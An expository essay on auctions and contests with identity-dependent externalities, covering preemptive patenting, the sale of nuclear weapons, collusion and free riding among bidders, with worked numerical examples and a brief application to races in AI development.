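# Racing to Prevent a Feared Rival from Winning: Auctions and Contests with Identity-Dependent Externalities

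## What it means to care who wins

The losers of an auction or a race often care a great deal about who wins, although the simplest economic models assume they do not. A firm that fails to get a patent suffers more when its closest competitor gets it than when a firm in some other market does. Economists call a gain or loss to a losing participant an identity-dependent externality when it depends on which other participant won. A participant whose victory would harm at least one of the others is a feared rival, and the others may spend money or effort just to stop it from winning.

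In 1992, the French food group BSN was fighting the Agnelli group, the Italian owner of Fiat, for control of the mineral-water maker Perrier. After months of dispute, BSN proposed a deal that would give control to Nestlé, a powerful competitor of its own. *The Economist* explained at the time that the head of BSN "fears the Agnellis more than Nestle", an explanation that Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) repeat in *Strategic Nonparticipation*.

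Economists first worked out this idea for patents and then for auctions in general. Researchers have since applied it to the development of artificial intelligence (AI), where a developer that wants to proceed carefully may believe that if it slows down, a careless or ill-intentioned competitor will win. The central question is when that belief keeps a safety-minded leader from giving up speed, or the race itself, for the sake of safety, and when it justifies going on. Most of the terms needed to answer it fit into a small table.

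### The payoff table

Take one participant, i, and one of its rivals, j. Before subtracting whatever i spends on winning, its payoffs are:

| Outcome | Payoff to i |
|---|---|
| i wins | v |
| Nobody wins | 0 |
| Rival j wins | −h, where the size of h depends on j |

Suppose v is 4 and i has two rivals, a harmless one with h = 0 and a feared one with h = 5. If the harmless rival will take the prize whenever i does not, losing leaves i with 0, so i will pay up to 4 to win. If the feared rival will take it, losing leaves i with −5, so i will pay up to 9, even though the prize itself is no more useful to i than before. In general, i will pay up to v + h, where h is the value for the rival who would otherwise win.

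So the most i will pay depends on who it thinks would win in its place. If i gives even odds to the feared rival winning and to nobody winning, it expects to lose 2.5 by dropping out, so it will pay up to 6.5. Jehiel and Moldovanu build their auction model on a table of this kind, with a separate harm for every pair of buyers. They also assume that nobody can, in their phrase, "escape to the moon", which matters for everything that follows. Under this assumption, a buyer who stays away from the auction still suffers if a feared rival wins it.

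The entries can also be positive, since a participant may be glad to see an ally win. *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (2019) uses this more general form, in which each buyer has one value for winning and a separate value for every other buyer's victory. With ten buyers, the model uses ten numbers per buyer instead of the one in an ordinary auction model.

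### Where the harm comes from

Jehiel and Moldovanu let the number h represent a physical effect, such as pollution from a neighbour's plant, or summarise the results of later dealings between the parties. In races for a technology, it helps to separate three sources of fear.

Lost profit is the most common reason to care who wins. The winner gets a better product or a lower cost and takes customers from the loser. Sports teams have a similar concern. Boosey and Brown (2022) point out in *Network Contest Games* that the Boston Red Sox would much rather see a star baseball player sign with the San Diego Padres than with the New York Yankees, who play in Boston's division.

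A hostile rival is one whose success would be bad for the others even if its technology worked safely, because of what it would do with the prize. The standard example, which *Sequential Auctions and Externalities* (2011) also uses, is an auction for nuclear weapons. A reckless rival is one that the others fear because it would take too few precautions. Even if it shares their aims, it could cause an accident that hurts them all.

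A little arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Let p be the chance that the rival's victory ends in disaster, D the damage that i then suffers, and L the loss that i suffers if the rival succeeds safely. Then

h = p × D + (1 − p) × L.

A reckless but friendly rival might have p = 0.5, D = 10 and L = 0, which gives h = 5. A careful but hostile one might have p = 0 and L = 5, which also gives h = 5. In an auction, i would bid the same against either. But if i could give both rivals a method that removed all risk of accidents, the reckless rival's h would fall to 0 while the hostile rival's would stay at 5. Sharing safety techniques can therefore reduce the fear of a rival's accidents, but not the fear of its hostility. Some models of AI races use a separate parameter, called enmity, for the dislike of a rival's safe success. Real rivals can be both hostile and reckless, and a participant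 may misjudge either trait.

Spite, unlike fear of a particular rival, is the wish to beat anyone. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) models bidders who dislike their rivals' surplus, which is the value of the prize to the rival minus the price the rival pays. A spiteful loser therefore minds losing less when the winner has overpaid, whereas a fearful loser suffers the same harm h whatever the winner paid. The paper finds that in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a spiteful bidder does best to bid more than the object is worth to it. Overbidding alone therefore does not prove that a bidder fears a particular rival.

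Spite looks very much like fear of lost profit when it has a business reason and a particular target. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, note that spite can stem from the long-term benefit of weakening a competitor as well as from psychology, and that a bidder may mind one rival's gain more than another's.

### Two incentives in a patent race

The payoff table contains two incentives that are easy to confuse. The stand-alone incentive, v, is what winning is worth compared with nobody winning. The preemption incentive, v + h, is what winning is worth compared with a particular rival winning. Patents are the classic setting for telling them apart, and the classic paper is *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery (1982).

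Suppose a monopolist earns 10. An inventor could patent a substitute that is no better than the monopolist's product. A new firm that held this patent could enter the market. Competition would then push prices down, and the two firms would earn 4 each.

| Outcome | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the patent | 10 | 0 |
| Incumbent gets the patent | 10 | 0 |
| Entrant gets the patent | 4 | 4 |

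The incumbent earns 10 whether it wins the patent or nobody does, so its stand-alone incentive is 0. It earns 4 if the entrant wins, so its preemption incentive is 10 − 4 = 6. The entrant earns 4 if it wins and nothing otherwise, so both of its incentives are 4. The incumbent will therefore outbid the entrant, even though it does not intend to use the patent.

Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that a monopolist's profit normally exceeds the combined profits of two competitors, so the incumbent would lose more from entry than the entrant would gain. In this example, entry reduces total profit from 10 to 8, and the difference of 2 is the gap between the two maximum bids. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, adds that the gap closes when the invention is "drastic", meaning so good that it makes the old technology worthless. The entrant would then become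 a monopolist itself and would gain as much as the incumbent would lose.

Rasmusen (1999), in *Entry*, gets a similar result from a model in which spending more on research raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If the new technology would earn less than the old one after the cost of introducing it, the incumbent spends more than the entrant and, if it wins, shelves the patent, which economists then call a sleeping patent. There is some empirical evidence that this strategy is profitable. Ceccagnoli found that patenting substitutes before potential competitors did improved the returns to research for incumbents with greater market power and for those facing a threat of entry.

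The result has limits, and several of them carry over to other kinds of race. One is that a participant that wants to block a rival must block every route the rival could take. If either of two patents would let the entrant into the market, the incumbent must buy both, and in Vickers's analysis it must pay the entrant's full value of 4 for each. It would pay 8 to prevent a loss of 6, so it gives up. Vickers also found that several incumbents may fail to keep a newcomer out where a single one would succeed, because each would like another to bear the cost.

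Trade between the parties can also overturn the result. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the result depends on an unstated assumption that the winner cannot sell or license the patent afterwards. If resale or licensing is possible, an entrant that is better at research always wins the race, because it can profit by dealing with the incumbent later. Vickers thought this objection was rarely decisive, partly because competition law would usually forbid a sale that recreated the monopoly. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied races in which the loser can license or copy the discovery and may benefit from it. When the loser does benefit, h in the payoff table is negative and the preemption incentive is smaller than the stand-alone incentive.

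For a dangerous technology, v in the table can be negative, which is rare for patents. Suppose that i, counting the chance of causing an accident itself, puts v at −2. It would prefer that nobody won. But if a feared rival with h = 5 would otherwise win, i's preemption incentive is −2 + 5 = 3, so it will pay to win. If the rival would otherwise win only with probability q, and nobody would win the rest of the time, i prefers winning only when −2 + 5q is above zero, or q is above 40 percent. Below that, fear of the rival does not justify continuing.

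### Equilibrium, and who pays

Each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as well as on what it would pay. The usual tool for analyzing such choices is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which no participant could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Suppose the firms in the patent example submit sealed bids in steps of 0.1, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. If the entrant bids 3.9 and the incumbent bids 4, the incumbent wins and keeps 10 − 4 = 6. Bidding more would only raise the price it pays. Bidding 3.9 would create a tie, and a coin toss would leave it with 5.05 on average. Bidding less than that would lose the patent and leave it with 4. The entrant earns nothing by losing, and to win outright it would have to bid at least 4.1 for a patent worth 4 to it. Neither firm can gain by changing its bid alone,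 so the bids are a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this one the incumbent spends 4 on a patent it will not use.

In that auction only the winner pays. But a firm that loses a patent race does not get its laboratory budget back, as Vickers points out. Economists call a competition in which everyone pays, win or lose, a contest. In an all-pay auction the highest bidder wins for certain. In a lottery contest each participant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so a participant who spends 3 against a rival's 1 wins three times in four.

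Bidding changes when losers must also pay their bids, as in an all-pay auction. Suppose two equal firms compete in such an auction for a prize worth 4. No pair of fixed bids is stable. A firm that expects to lose would do better to bid nothing. If the two are tied, either would gain by bidding slightly more. If one bids nothing, the other wants to win with the smallest bid it can make, which the first would then want to top. In equilibrium, each firm uses a mixed strategy, picking its bid at random with every amount between 0 and 4 equally likely. A bid of 3 then wins three-quarters of the time, for an average prize of 3, which equals the bid. On average, the two firms together spend 4, the whole value of the prize.

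In the earlier example, where the incumbent would pay 6 and the entrant 4, the order of moves also matters if both forfeit what they spend. Vickers shows that if the incumbent must commit first, it has to spend 4 to deter the entrant. If the entrant must go first, it spends nothing, because it knows the incumbent would top any bid it could afford, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing. A participant known to have the stronger motive may therefore not need to spend much if it can wait and respond. Vickers and Christopher Harris reached a related conclusion for a race with many steps, in which a player gains a strategic advantage from wanting only to stop the other from winning. Their model leaves out uncertainty about how research will turn out, though. Reinganum (1983), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, found that this uncertainty can reverse the incumbent's advantage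 when the invention is drastic. The incumbent already earns a profit, and researching more slowly delays the discovery, its own or the entrant's, that would end that profit.

Whether a firm speeds up or slows down when its rival speeds up depends on which of the two incentives is larger. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, call them the profit incentive and the competitive threat. Doraszelski (2008) explains them using the firm's reaction curve, which gives its best research effort for each level of the rival's effort. The profit incentive is the firm's response to a rival that does nothing, and the competitive threat is its response to a rival whose effort is unlimited. If the competitive threat is larger, the curve slopes upward, and the firm speeds up when its rival does.

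## Selling a dangerous object: the nuclear weapons model

In the patent examples, the prize went to whichever firm bid or spent the most. When someone already owns the prize, the owner can also charge for keeping it from particular buyers. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, worked out the most that such an owner can earn. Their motivating example was Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear missiles and received large payments from the United States and Russia while it dismantled them.

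In the nuclear weapons model, the seller often earns most by selling to nobody. A safety-minded participant in a race might want that outcome, so the conditions that produce it are worth examining.

### One object and a table of harms

A seller offers one indivisible object to several buyers. The buyers' payoffs are those in the earlier table, with a separate h for each rival, except that "nobody wins" now means the seller keeps the object. In the simplest version, everyone knows all the payoffs. The following example has three buyers, and the first two fear the third.

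| | Value of the object | Harm if buyer 1 gets it | Harm if buyer 2 gets it | Harm if buyer 3 gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 4 | – | 3 | 10 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | 3 | – | 10 |
| Buyer 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | – |

The seller first announces the rules of the sale and commits to them. The buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part, and those who take part act under the rules. The seller cannot take money from a buyer who stays away or force the object on it. As before, though, staying away does not protect a buyer from a feared rival.

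In standard auction theory, a buyer who doesn't participate gets a fixed payoff, usually 0. In this model, that payoff depends on what the seller does with the object, so the seller can choose how badly a buyer does by staying out.

### The threat that brings everyone in

The seller's best scheme specifies an outcome for every possible turnout:

- If everyone takes part, the seller picks the outcome with the highest total payoff, which may be to keep the object, and charges each buyer for avoiding its worst fear.
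- If one buyer stays away, the seller sells to the participant whom the absentee fears most.
- If two or more stay away, the seller sells to whichever participant comes first on the list.
- If nobody takes part, the seller keeps the object and collects nothing.

Suppose buyers 2 and 3 are taking part and buyer 1 is deciding whether to join. If it stays away, the seller will sell to buyer 3, and buyer 1 will lose 10. If it joins, the seller will keep the object and charge buyer 1 one coin less than 10, where a coin is the smallest unit of money. So buyer 1 is one coin better off if it joins.

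The seller sets the payments so that each buyer is also better off joining at every other turnout. If only buyer 3 is taking part, buyer 1 will lose 10 whether it joins or not, so the seller gives it a coin for joining. If nobody else is taking part, buyer 1 can have the object for 4 minus a coin. Taking part is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. All three buyers take part, so the seller never has to carry out a threat.

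The seller then keeps the object, because any sale would have a negative net social value. A sale to buyer 1 would create a value of 4 and harm each of the others by 3, for a net of 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. A sale to buyer 2 would also come to −2, and a sale to buyer 3 to 6 − 10 − 10 = −14. Ignoring the coins, the seller collects 10 + 10 + 3 = 23, which is more than any buyer would have paid for the object itself. Buyers 1 and 2 would each pay at most 4 + 10 = 14 to buy it rather than let buyer 3 have it, and buyer 3 would pay at most 6 + 3 = 9 to buy it rather than let one of them have it.

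Each buyer would have had a payoff of 0 if the seller had kept the object, but instead ends up exactly as badly off as if its worst fear had come true. Economists would still call the outcome efficient, because no other use of the object would raise the total payoff of the buyers and the seller. That total is 0, since the seller gains 23 and the buyers together lose 23.

### The revenue formula

Let H_i be buyer i's worst fear, meaning the largest harm that any rival's purchase could do to it. Let W be the highest net social value that any sale could achieve. Then, again ignoring the coins,

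revenue = (H_1 + H_2 + … + H_n) + max(0, W).

In the example W is −2, so the seller's revenue comes only from the buyers' fears. If buyer 1's value were 9 instead of 4, a sale to it would have a net social value of 9 − 3 − 3 = 3, and the seller would sell to it for 9 + 10 = 19. Buyer 2 would get nothing but would still pay 7, the difference between the harm of 10 it would suffer by staying away and the harm of 3 it suffers from the sale. Buyer 3 would pay nothing, because a sale to buyer 1 is as bad for it as anything the seller could threaten. The total is 26, the earlier 23 plus the sale's net social value of 3.

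No other scheme can earn more. A buyer can always stay away, and the seller can then leave it with no less than −H_i, its worst fear, so no buyer will accept a lower payoff. The seller's revenue is the total value created minus the buyers' payoffs. The total value is at most max(0, W), and the buyers' payoffs sum to at least minus the sum of the H_i, so revenue is at most max(0, W) plus the sum of the H_i. Kodritsch (2011), in *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, describes the seller as collecting the buyers' worst fears on top of the whole social surplus.

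When W is negative, the formula does not include the values, so the seller in the example would still collect 23 if the object were useless to all three buyers. This fits the Ukrainian case, in which the two countries that paid had no use for the missiles.

The same method works if some buyers would benefit from a rival's purchase. The seller then threatens each buyer with the outcome worst for that buyer if it doesn't take part, which may be no sale.

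### Hidden values and hidden dangers

So far, the seller has known everything about the buyers. Jehiel and colleagues also study the case where only the buyer knows what the object is worth to it and how much harm it would do to others with the object. Their worked example has two buyers. Each buyer's value and the harm it would do to the other are independent, and each is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

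Without harms, the seller should set a reserve price of 1/2, keeping the object unless some buyer will pay at least that much. With the harms, the best reserve price is 3/4. The seller counts a sale to a buyer with value v as worth only 2v − 1, because it has to leave high-value buyers some profit to stop them from posing as low-value ones. It then subtracts 1/2, the average harm that a sale does to the other buyer, because the other buyer will pay that much less. The result, 2v − 3/2, is positive only when v is above 3/4.

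A buyer whose value is below 3/4 has no chance of getting the object, yet it pays a fee of 3/8 to take part. If it stays away, the seller will sell to the other buyer, and the buyer who stayed away will lose 1/2 on average. If it takes part, the other buyer will still win one time in four, for an average loss of 1/8. The fee equals the difference between these two losses. A higher reserve price therefore also lets the seller charge more for taking part, because selling less often makes taking part safer.

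The seller's expected revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11, which is more than the object could be worth to either buyer. Without the harms, the best auction would bring in 5/12, or about 0.42.

With full information, the seller always chose the efficient outcome. Now the seller may keep the object when a sale would be efficient, or sell it when a sale would be inefficient. Suppose the higher of the two values is 0.7 and this buyer would cause a harm of only 0.1. A sale would add 0.6 to the total payoff, but the seller refuses because 0.7 is below the reserve price. The seller is acting like a monopolist who restricts supply to raise the price.

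Selling too often is the more surprising error. Suppose the buyer with the higher value has a value of 0.8 and would do a harm of 0.95. The sale goes through, although it lowers the total payoff by 0.15. The buyer's willingness to pay does not depend on the harm it would do to others, so its bid contains no information about how dangerous it is. The seller can only allow for the average danger, so a reckless buyer and a careful one with the same value get the object on the same terms.

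The outcome is different when a buyer's danger rises in a known way with how much the buyer values the object, because the seller can then infer the danger from the bid. If value rises faster than the total harm, the seller's only error is to sell too rarely.

### Hidden fears

A buyer may also be the only one who knows how much it fears each rival. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) studies this case. Each buyer has a private payoff for every possible winner, and it cannot express them all in a single bid. In a second-price auction among buyers who look alike to the seller, each bids its own value plus the average harm it would suffer if a rival won. A buyer with a value of 4 who would lose 3 if one rival won and 10 if the other did bids 4 + 6.5 = 10.5, the same as a buyer who values the object at 10.5 and fears nobody.

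A reserve price can hurt the seller in this setting because it shuts out some buyers. The remaining buyers then have less to fear from staying away, so the seller collects less from them. In an example with two buyers whose values and harms are uniformly distributed, a seller with little reason to keep the object should set no reserve price. If keeping the object becomes valuable enough to the seller, the best reserve price jumps from 0 to above 0.2071.

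The 1996 example gave the opposite result because every buyer expected the same loss from the seller's threat, so the seller knew what fee to charge. Here, some buyers fear nothing, and the seller cannot tell which ones. It cannot charge everyone for protection, so it earns money from buyers' fear only through their bids.

When buyers' fears are private, a seller may also sell too often or too rarely. *The Role of Outside Options in Auction Design* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2007) considers two firms that want the same advertising slot. Each firm has a private cost c between 0 and 1. It gains 1 − c if it gets the slot and loses 2c if its rival does, so a higher cost makes winning less valuable and losing to the rival worse. Suppose firm 1 has the higher cost. Selling to it is efficient if c₁ + 2c₂ is below 1. If the seller must keep the slot whenever a firm stays away, it sells only when that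 sum is below 1/2, which is not often enough. If the seller can threaten to give the slot to the absent firm's rival, it sells whenever the sum is below 2, which is far too often.

The seller sells too often because a fearful firm can pose as an unafraid one to get better terms. Whenever the seller keeps the slot, the fearful firm escapes a harm without having paid the full price of escaping it. Selling more often takes that gain away. Figueroa and Skreta also show that the excess disappears in this example if each firm's loss is a fixed amount that everyone knows. So a seller may sell too often because it doesn't know either how dangerous the buyers are or how afraid they are, but the harms alone are not enough to cause this.

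A threat can also make a sale more efficient. In another of their examples, a small developer owns a technology that is worthless to it but worth between $0 and $500,000 to one large company, depending on the company's private cost. Without a threat, the developer does best by asking $250,000, which the company accepts half the time. Now suppose the developer could also release the technology to everyone, which would help the company if its costs were very low and hurt it otherwise. The developer's best plan is to announce that, if the company refuses to buy, it will toss a coin to decide whether to keep the technology or release it. It can then ask $450,000, which the company always accepts, so the developer earns more and the technology always goes to the firm that can use it. The published version, *The role of optimal threats in auction design* (2009), likewise concludes that the best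 threats sometimes lead to an efficient sale and sometimes to too many sales.

### Can the seller keep its word?

All of these results require the seller to carry out what it has announced, even when it would rather not. The developer's threat is believable because, after a refusal, the developer loses nothing whichever way the coin lands. It is harder for the nuclear seller to make a believable threat.

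Suppose that buyer 1 in the three-buyer example stays away, even though the seller has promised to sell to buyer 3 if it does. Buyer 3 will pay at most 9, and buyer 2 will pay nothing, because its worst outcome will happen whether or not it pays. If the seller broke its promise, it could run the same scheme on buyers 2 and 3 alone and sell to buyer 2 for 14. Keeping the promise would therefore cost the seller 5. If buyer 1 expects the seller to break it, buyer 1 expects to lose only 3 by staying away, instead of 10, and will not pay more than 3 to prevent a sale.

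The promise not to sell is just as unreliable, because after collecting 23 the seller still has the object and could offer it again. Jehiel and colleagues point out that Ukraine could solve this problem by destroying the weapons. They expect the outcome to be further from the social optimum when a seller cannot commit, even if everyone knows all the values and harms.

Buyers can also undo the seller's decision by reselling the object. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) reports that if commitments are weak, resale is possible and the parties are patient, the object's first owner makes no difference in the long run. The final owner may not be the efficient one, so it may be better to choose the first owner well and restrict resale.

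The model also takes the harms as fixed. The seller cannot sell the object on condition that the buyer uses it safely. An enforceable contract of this kind would reduce h directly, and the seller would have less fear to profit from.

### Could the buyers refuse together?

The buyers would all gain if none of them took part. The seller would keep the object, nobody would pay, and their payoffs would all be 0 instead of −10, −10 and −3. But if the others stay away, buyer 3 can buy the object for 6 minus a coin. It then gains a coin, and each of the others loses 10. Buyers 1 and 2 have the same incentive to take part.

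Jehiel and colleagues show that every such pact fails in this way if the buyers cannot pay one another, because some members of any group that agrees to deviate will want to break the agreement. One coin is a weak temptation, but the seller could strengthen it by promising the object free to anyone who turns up alone. This promise would cost the seller nothing, since in equilibrium nobody turns up alone.

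The result changes if buyers can make side payments to one another. For almost any outcome the seller might bring about, there is then an agreement that leaves every member of the group better off, unless one buyer values the object very highly compared with everything else at stake. But a seller that can foresee the agreement can design a sale that tempts some members to break it, so the advantage lies with whichever side can respond to the other's plan.

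Whether side payments are realistic depends on who would have to pay whom. Jehiel and colleagues thought that the United States and Russia could well have coordinated, but found it harder to imagine the United States credibly paying potential buyers in the Middle East not to buy. *Collusion in Auctions with Externalities* (Caillaud and Jehiel, 1998) finds that collusion may also work only imperfectly when a rival's victory is worse than no sale, whereas colluding buyers in a standard auction can eliminate competition even if they have private information. For harms of intermediate size, the seller's best auction leads the colluding buyers to an outcome that is not the best one for them.

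Even with full information, a stable agreement may not exist. Jehiel and Moldovanu note that harms of this kind can leave the core empty. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of participants could improve on by making its own arrangement, so if it is empty, some group has a reason to break away from any agreement.

### Destroying the object

The 1996 model assumes that "no sale" does not harm the buyers, which is a poor assumption when they fear the seller. Lu (2006), in *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons*, distinguishes keeping the object from destroying it, and lets the seller either destroy it or threaten to. Destruction is a threat to a buyer who would benefit if anyone else owned the object.

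According to a revised version, *Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (2007), the seller should destroy an unsold object if the total harm to the buyers from the seller keeping it exceeds its value to the seller plus the cost of destroying it. This condition leaves aside any concern the buyers have about how much money changes hands.

Suppose the seller in the three-buyer example values the object at 1, would harm each buyer by 2 if it kept the object, and can destroy it at a cost of 1. The seller should destroy it because the total harm of 6 exceeds the object's value to the seller plus the cost of destruction, which is 2. If the seller kept the object, each buyer would still suffer a harm of 2, so they would pay only 8, 8 and 1, and the seller would have 18 including the object's value. If it commits to destroying the object, the buyers pay 10, 10 and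 3, and the seller has 22 after the cost of destruction.

Lu concludes that a seller dismantles the object because of the harm done by its own possession. Harm among the buyers can explain why a seller does not sell, but not why it destroys the object instead of keeping it.

If the seller keeping the object would harm each buyer in the example by 12 instead of 2, every buyer would fear that outcome most. The seller could then collect 36 for destroying the object and keep 35 after paying the cost of destruction. Once the seller is frightening enough, becoming more frightening raises its revenue. Lu offers this as an explanation of why North Korea has tried to convince other countries that its nuclear weapons are powerful. Although paying for disarmament removes a danger, the prospect of payment rewards anyone who can create a danger or appear to.

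### A race with no seller

In a race for a new technology, nobody owns the prize at the start, but a participant who drops out is still exposed to whatever the winner does.

The problem of hidden danger also arises in a race. A racer's effort depends on what it hopes to gain and what it fears from others, not on the harm it would do to them, so the competition does not favour the safest participant. A race may do worse than the auction, because no seller raises the reserve price to account for the average danger.

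The efficient outcome in the example, where nobody gets the object, depends on a seller who can withhold it. Without a seller, all three participants must hold back at once, and the temptation that broke the buyers' pact is stronger. A buyer who turned up alone had to pay almost as much as the object was worth to it, whereas a participant who races alone may spend little to win and keep most of the value. The object is worth 6 to participant 3, and if participant 1 expects participant 3 to race for it, participant 1 will spend up to 14 to get it first.

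In the auction, the buyers pay the 23 to the seller, so it is a loss to them but not to the group as a whole. In a race, participants spend their money on trying to win. Much of that spending may be wasted, and none of it buys a promise that nobody will win.

A race is less harsh in one respect, because a participant who leaves faces whoever would win without it, while the seller arranges for each absentee to face the rival it fears most. If participant 1 drops out, participant 2 still has a reason to spend up to 14 against participant 3, who will spend at most 9. If participant 2 is likely to win, participant 1 can expect to lose about 3 by leaving, so the prospect of losing 10 is a poor reason to continue.

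Side payments could in principle replace the seller. If participant 3 won, it would gain 6 and participants 1 and 2 would together lose 20, so if they paid it between 6 and 20 to stay out, all three would be better off than if it won. But participants 1 and 2 would also have to hold back, someone would have to check that all three did, and participant 3 would have the same reason as Lu's seller to exaggerate the danger it poses.

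Some races include a participant much like the seller. Jehiel and colleagues list the sale of an important input to competing firms among the uses of their model. A supplier of something every racer needs could refuse to sell it to any of them. It could also, like the weapons seller, charge each racer for keeping it from the others.

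## Ordinary auctions with one feared bidder

Most sellers accept the highest bid and charge the losers nothing, rather than designing the sale around the buyers' fears. Under these rules, a worried bidder can keep the object from a feared rival only by buying it, and its purchase protects all the other worried bidders for free.

### One pays and the other benefits

Consider a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A feared bidder values the object at 6. Two worried bidders, A and B, value it at 4 each and lose 5 if the feared bidder wins. Nobody minds if A or B wins.

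The feared bidder bids its value, 6. A will pay up to 9 if the feared bidder would otherwise win, but only 4 if B would, and the same goes for B. If A bids 9 and B bids 4, A wins at a price of 6.

| | Bid | Payoff | Best alternative | Payoff from the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Let the feared bidder win | −5 |
| B | 4 | 0 | Outbid A | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| Feared bidder | 6 | 0 | Outbid A | 6 − 9 = −3 |

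Nobody gains by changing only its own bid, so the bids are a Nash equilibrium. In a second equilibrium, B bids 9 and A bids 4. The feared bidder loses in both, but A and B each prefer the equilibrium in which the other does the blocking. In their 2005 survey, Jehiel and Moldovanu compare this to a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give in first.

### When each waits for the other

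If the bids are sealed and A and B have not agreed which of them will block the feared bidder, each has to guess what the other will do. Hoppe, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2004), in *License Auctions and Market Structure*, analyze the case where the worried bidders use the same strategy. Each chooses at random between blocking, by bidding just enough to beat the feared bidder, and bidding low.

Suppose B blocks with probability q. If A also blocks, they tie, and A wins half the time. A loses 2 when it wins, so it loses 1 on average. If A blocks and B does not, A loses 2. A's expected payoff from blocking is therefore −2(1 − q) − q = −2 + q. If A bids low, it loses nothing when B blocks and 5 when B does not, so its expected payoff is −5(1 − q). A is willing to choose at random only if these two payoffs are equal, which happens when q = 3/4.

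The feared bidder then wins whenever A and B both bid low, which happens one time in 16. A and B each lose 1.25 on average. If they instead tossed a coin beforehand to decide who would block, they would each lose 1 on average, and the feared bidder would never win.

The same calculation for other levels of harm gives these results:

| Harm to each worried bidder | Chance that each one blocks | Chance that the feared bidder wins | Average loss to each worried bidder |
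|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3/4 | 6.25% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 8/9 | 1.2% | 1.11 |

In the first row, each worried bidder will pay at most 5.5, so neither can beat the feared bidder's 6. Together they lose 3 when the feared bidder wins, although blocking it would have cost them only 2. In the other rows, a greater harm makes both worried bidders so much more likely to block that their average loss falls. Hoppe and colleagues find that worried bidders would gain most from an agreement when the harm is neither very small nor very large.

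With a harm of 5, adding a third worried bidder raises the feared bidder's chance of winning from 6 to 11 percent, because each worried bidder then blocks only about 52 percent of the time. Hoppe and colleagues show that this risk grows with the number of worried bidders unless the harm also grows relative to the net cost of blocking.

Ju and Yoo (2021), in *Entry Deterrence and Free Riding in License Auctions*, find that an established firm that would lose more from a newcomer's entry blocks it less often than one that would lose less. Suppose A would lose 10 and B would lose 5. A will risk bidding low only if B is very likely to block, so in equilibrium B blocks with probability 8/9 and A with probability 3/4. This result depends on each bidder knowing the other's payoffs and randomising in exactly the right proportions. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave at all like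 this.

A large advance by a weak competitor can be harder to block than a small one. Jehiel and Moldovanu study three firms that sell the same product. Only the third firm, which is the least efficient, can use a new cost-saving patent. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and the firms' unit costs are 20, 20 and 40. If the patent cuts the third firm's cost to 36, that firm gains 39 and each of the others loses 49, so either of them would pay to block it. If the patent cuts the cost to 20, the third firm gains 375 and each of the others loses 225. Neither will block it alone, although their combined loss of 450 exceeds the third firm's gain. Consumers are better off when blocking fails because they benefit from cheaper production.

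Selling two objects instead of one can end the waiting. Suppose each bidder can buy only one, both winners pay the third-highest bid, and the feared bidder does the same harm with either object. In one equilibrium, A and B both bid 9 and buy one each at a price of 6. If either stopped bidding, the feared bidder would get an object, so neither can leave the blocking to the other. This is why Hoppe and colleagues conclude that a government that auctions more licences may end up with fewer new firms in the market. But the protection costs more, because A and B now lose 2 each instead of 2 between them.

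### Staying out on purpose

A worried bidder can also pressure the other by withdrawing before the auction starts. If A publicly withdraws, B faces the feared bidder alone and will bid up to 9. B wins at a price of 6 and loses 2, while A loses nothing. Jehiel and Moldovanu call this strategic nonparticipation. In an auction without externalities, a bidder never gains by staying away, since it can always bid low.

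Withdrawing is a good plan only if the other bidder stays. Suppose A and B must decide simultaneously whether to take part, and that if both do, they bid at random as before and lose 1.25 each on average. If B takes part with probability p, A gets −1.25p − 2(1 − p) by taking part and −5(1 − p) by staying out. A is indifferent between the two when p is 12/17, or about 71 percent. If both take part with this probability, the feared bidder wins about 12 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as when neither could withdraw.

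Firms can also divide the work of keeping out an entrant less evenly, without any agreement. *Precautionary Bidding in a Dynamic Model of Discrete Noncooperative Entry Deterrence* (Das Varma, 2004) models two established firms that each privately know how much a licence is worth to them. In one equilibrium, the first firm always takes part, in case the second does not, and the second takes part only if it values the licence highly enough. Their bids look much like a cartel's, so an observer could mistake free riding for collusion.

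A bidder may also stay out to calm a rival that is bidding out of fear. Jehiel and Moldovanu explain BSN's behaviour in the battle for Perrier this way. The following numbers are invented but fit their explanation.

| | Value of Perrier | Harm if Agnelli wins | Harm if BSN wins | Harm if Nestlé wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnelli | 4 | – | 10 | 1 |
| BSN | 4 | 8 | – | 3 |
| Nestlé | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |

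If Agnelli, BSN and Nestlé all bid, Agnelli will pay up to 14 to keep Perrier from BSN, and BSN will pay up to 12 to keep Perrier from Agnelli. Agnelli wins and BSN loses 8. If BSN withdraws, Agnelli only needs to keep Perrier from Nestlé and will pay no more than 5. Nestlé will pay 6, so it wins, and BSN loses only 3. BSN loses less by withdrawing because Agnelli was bidding high mainly to keep Perrier from BSN.

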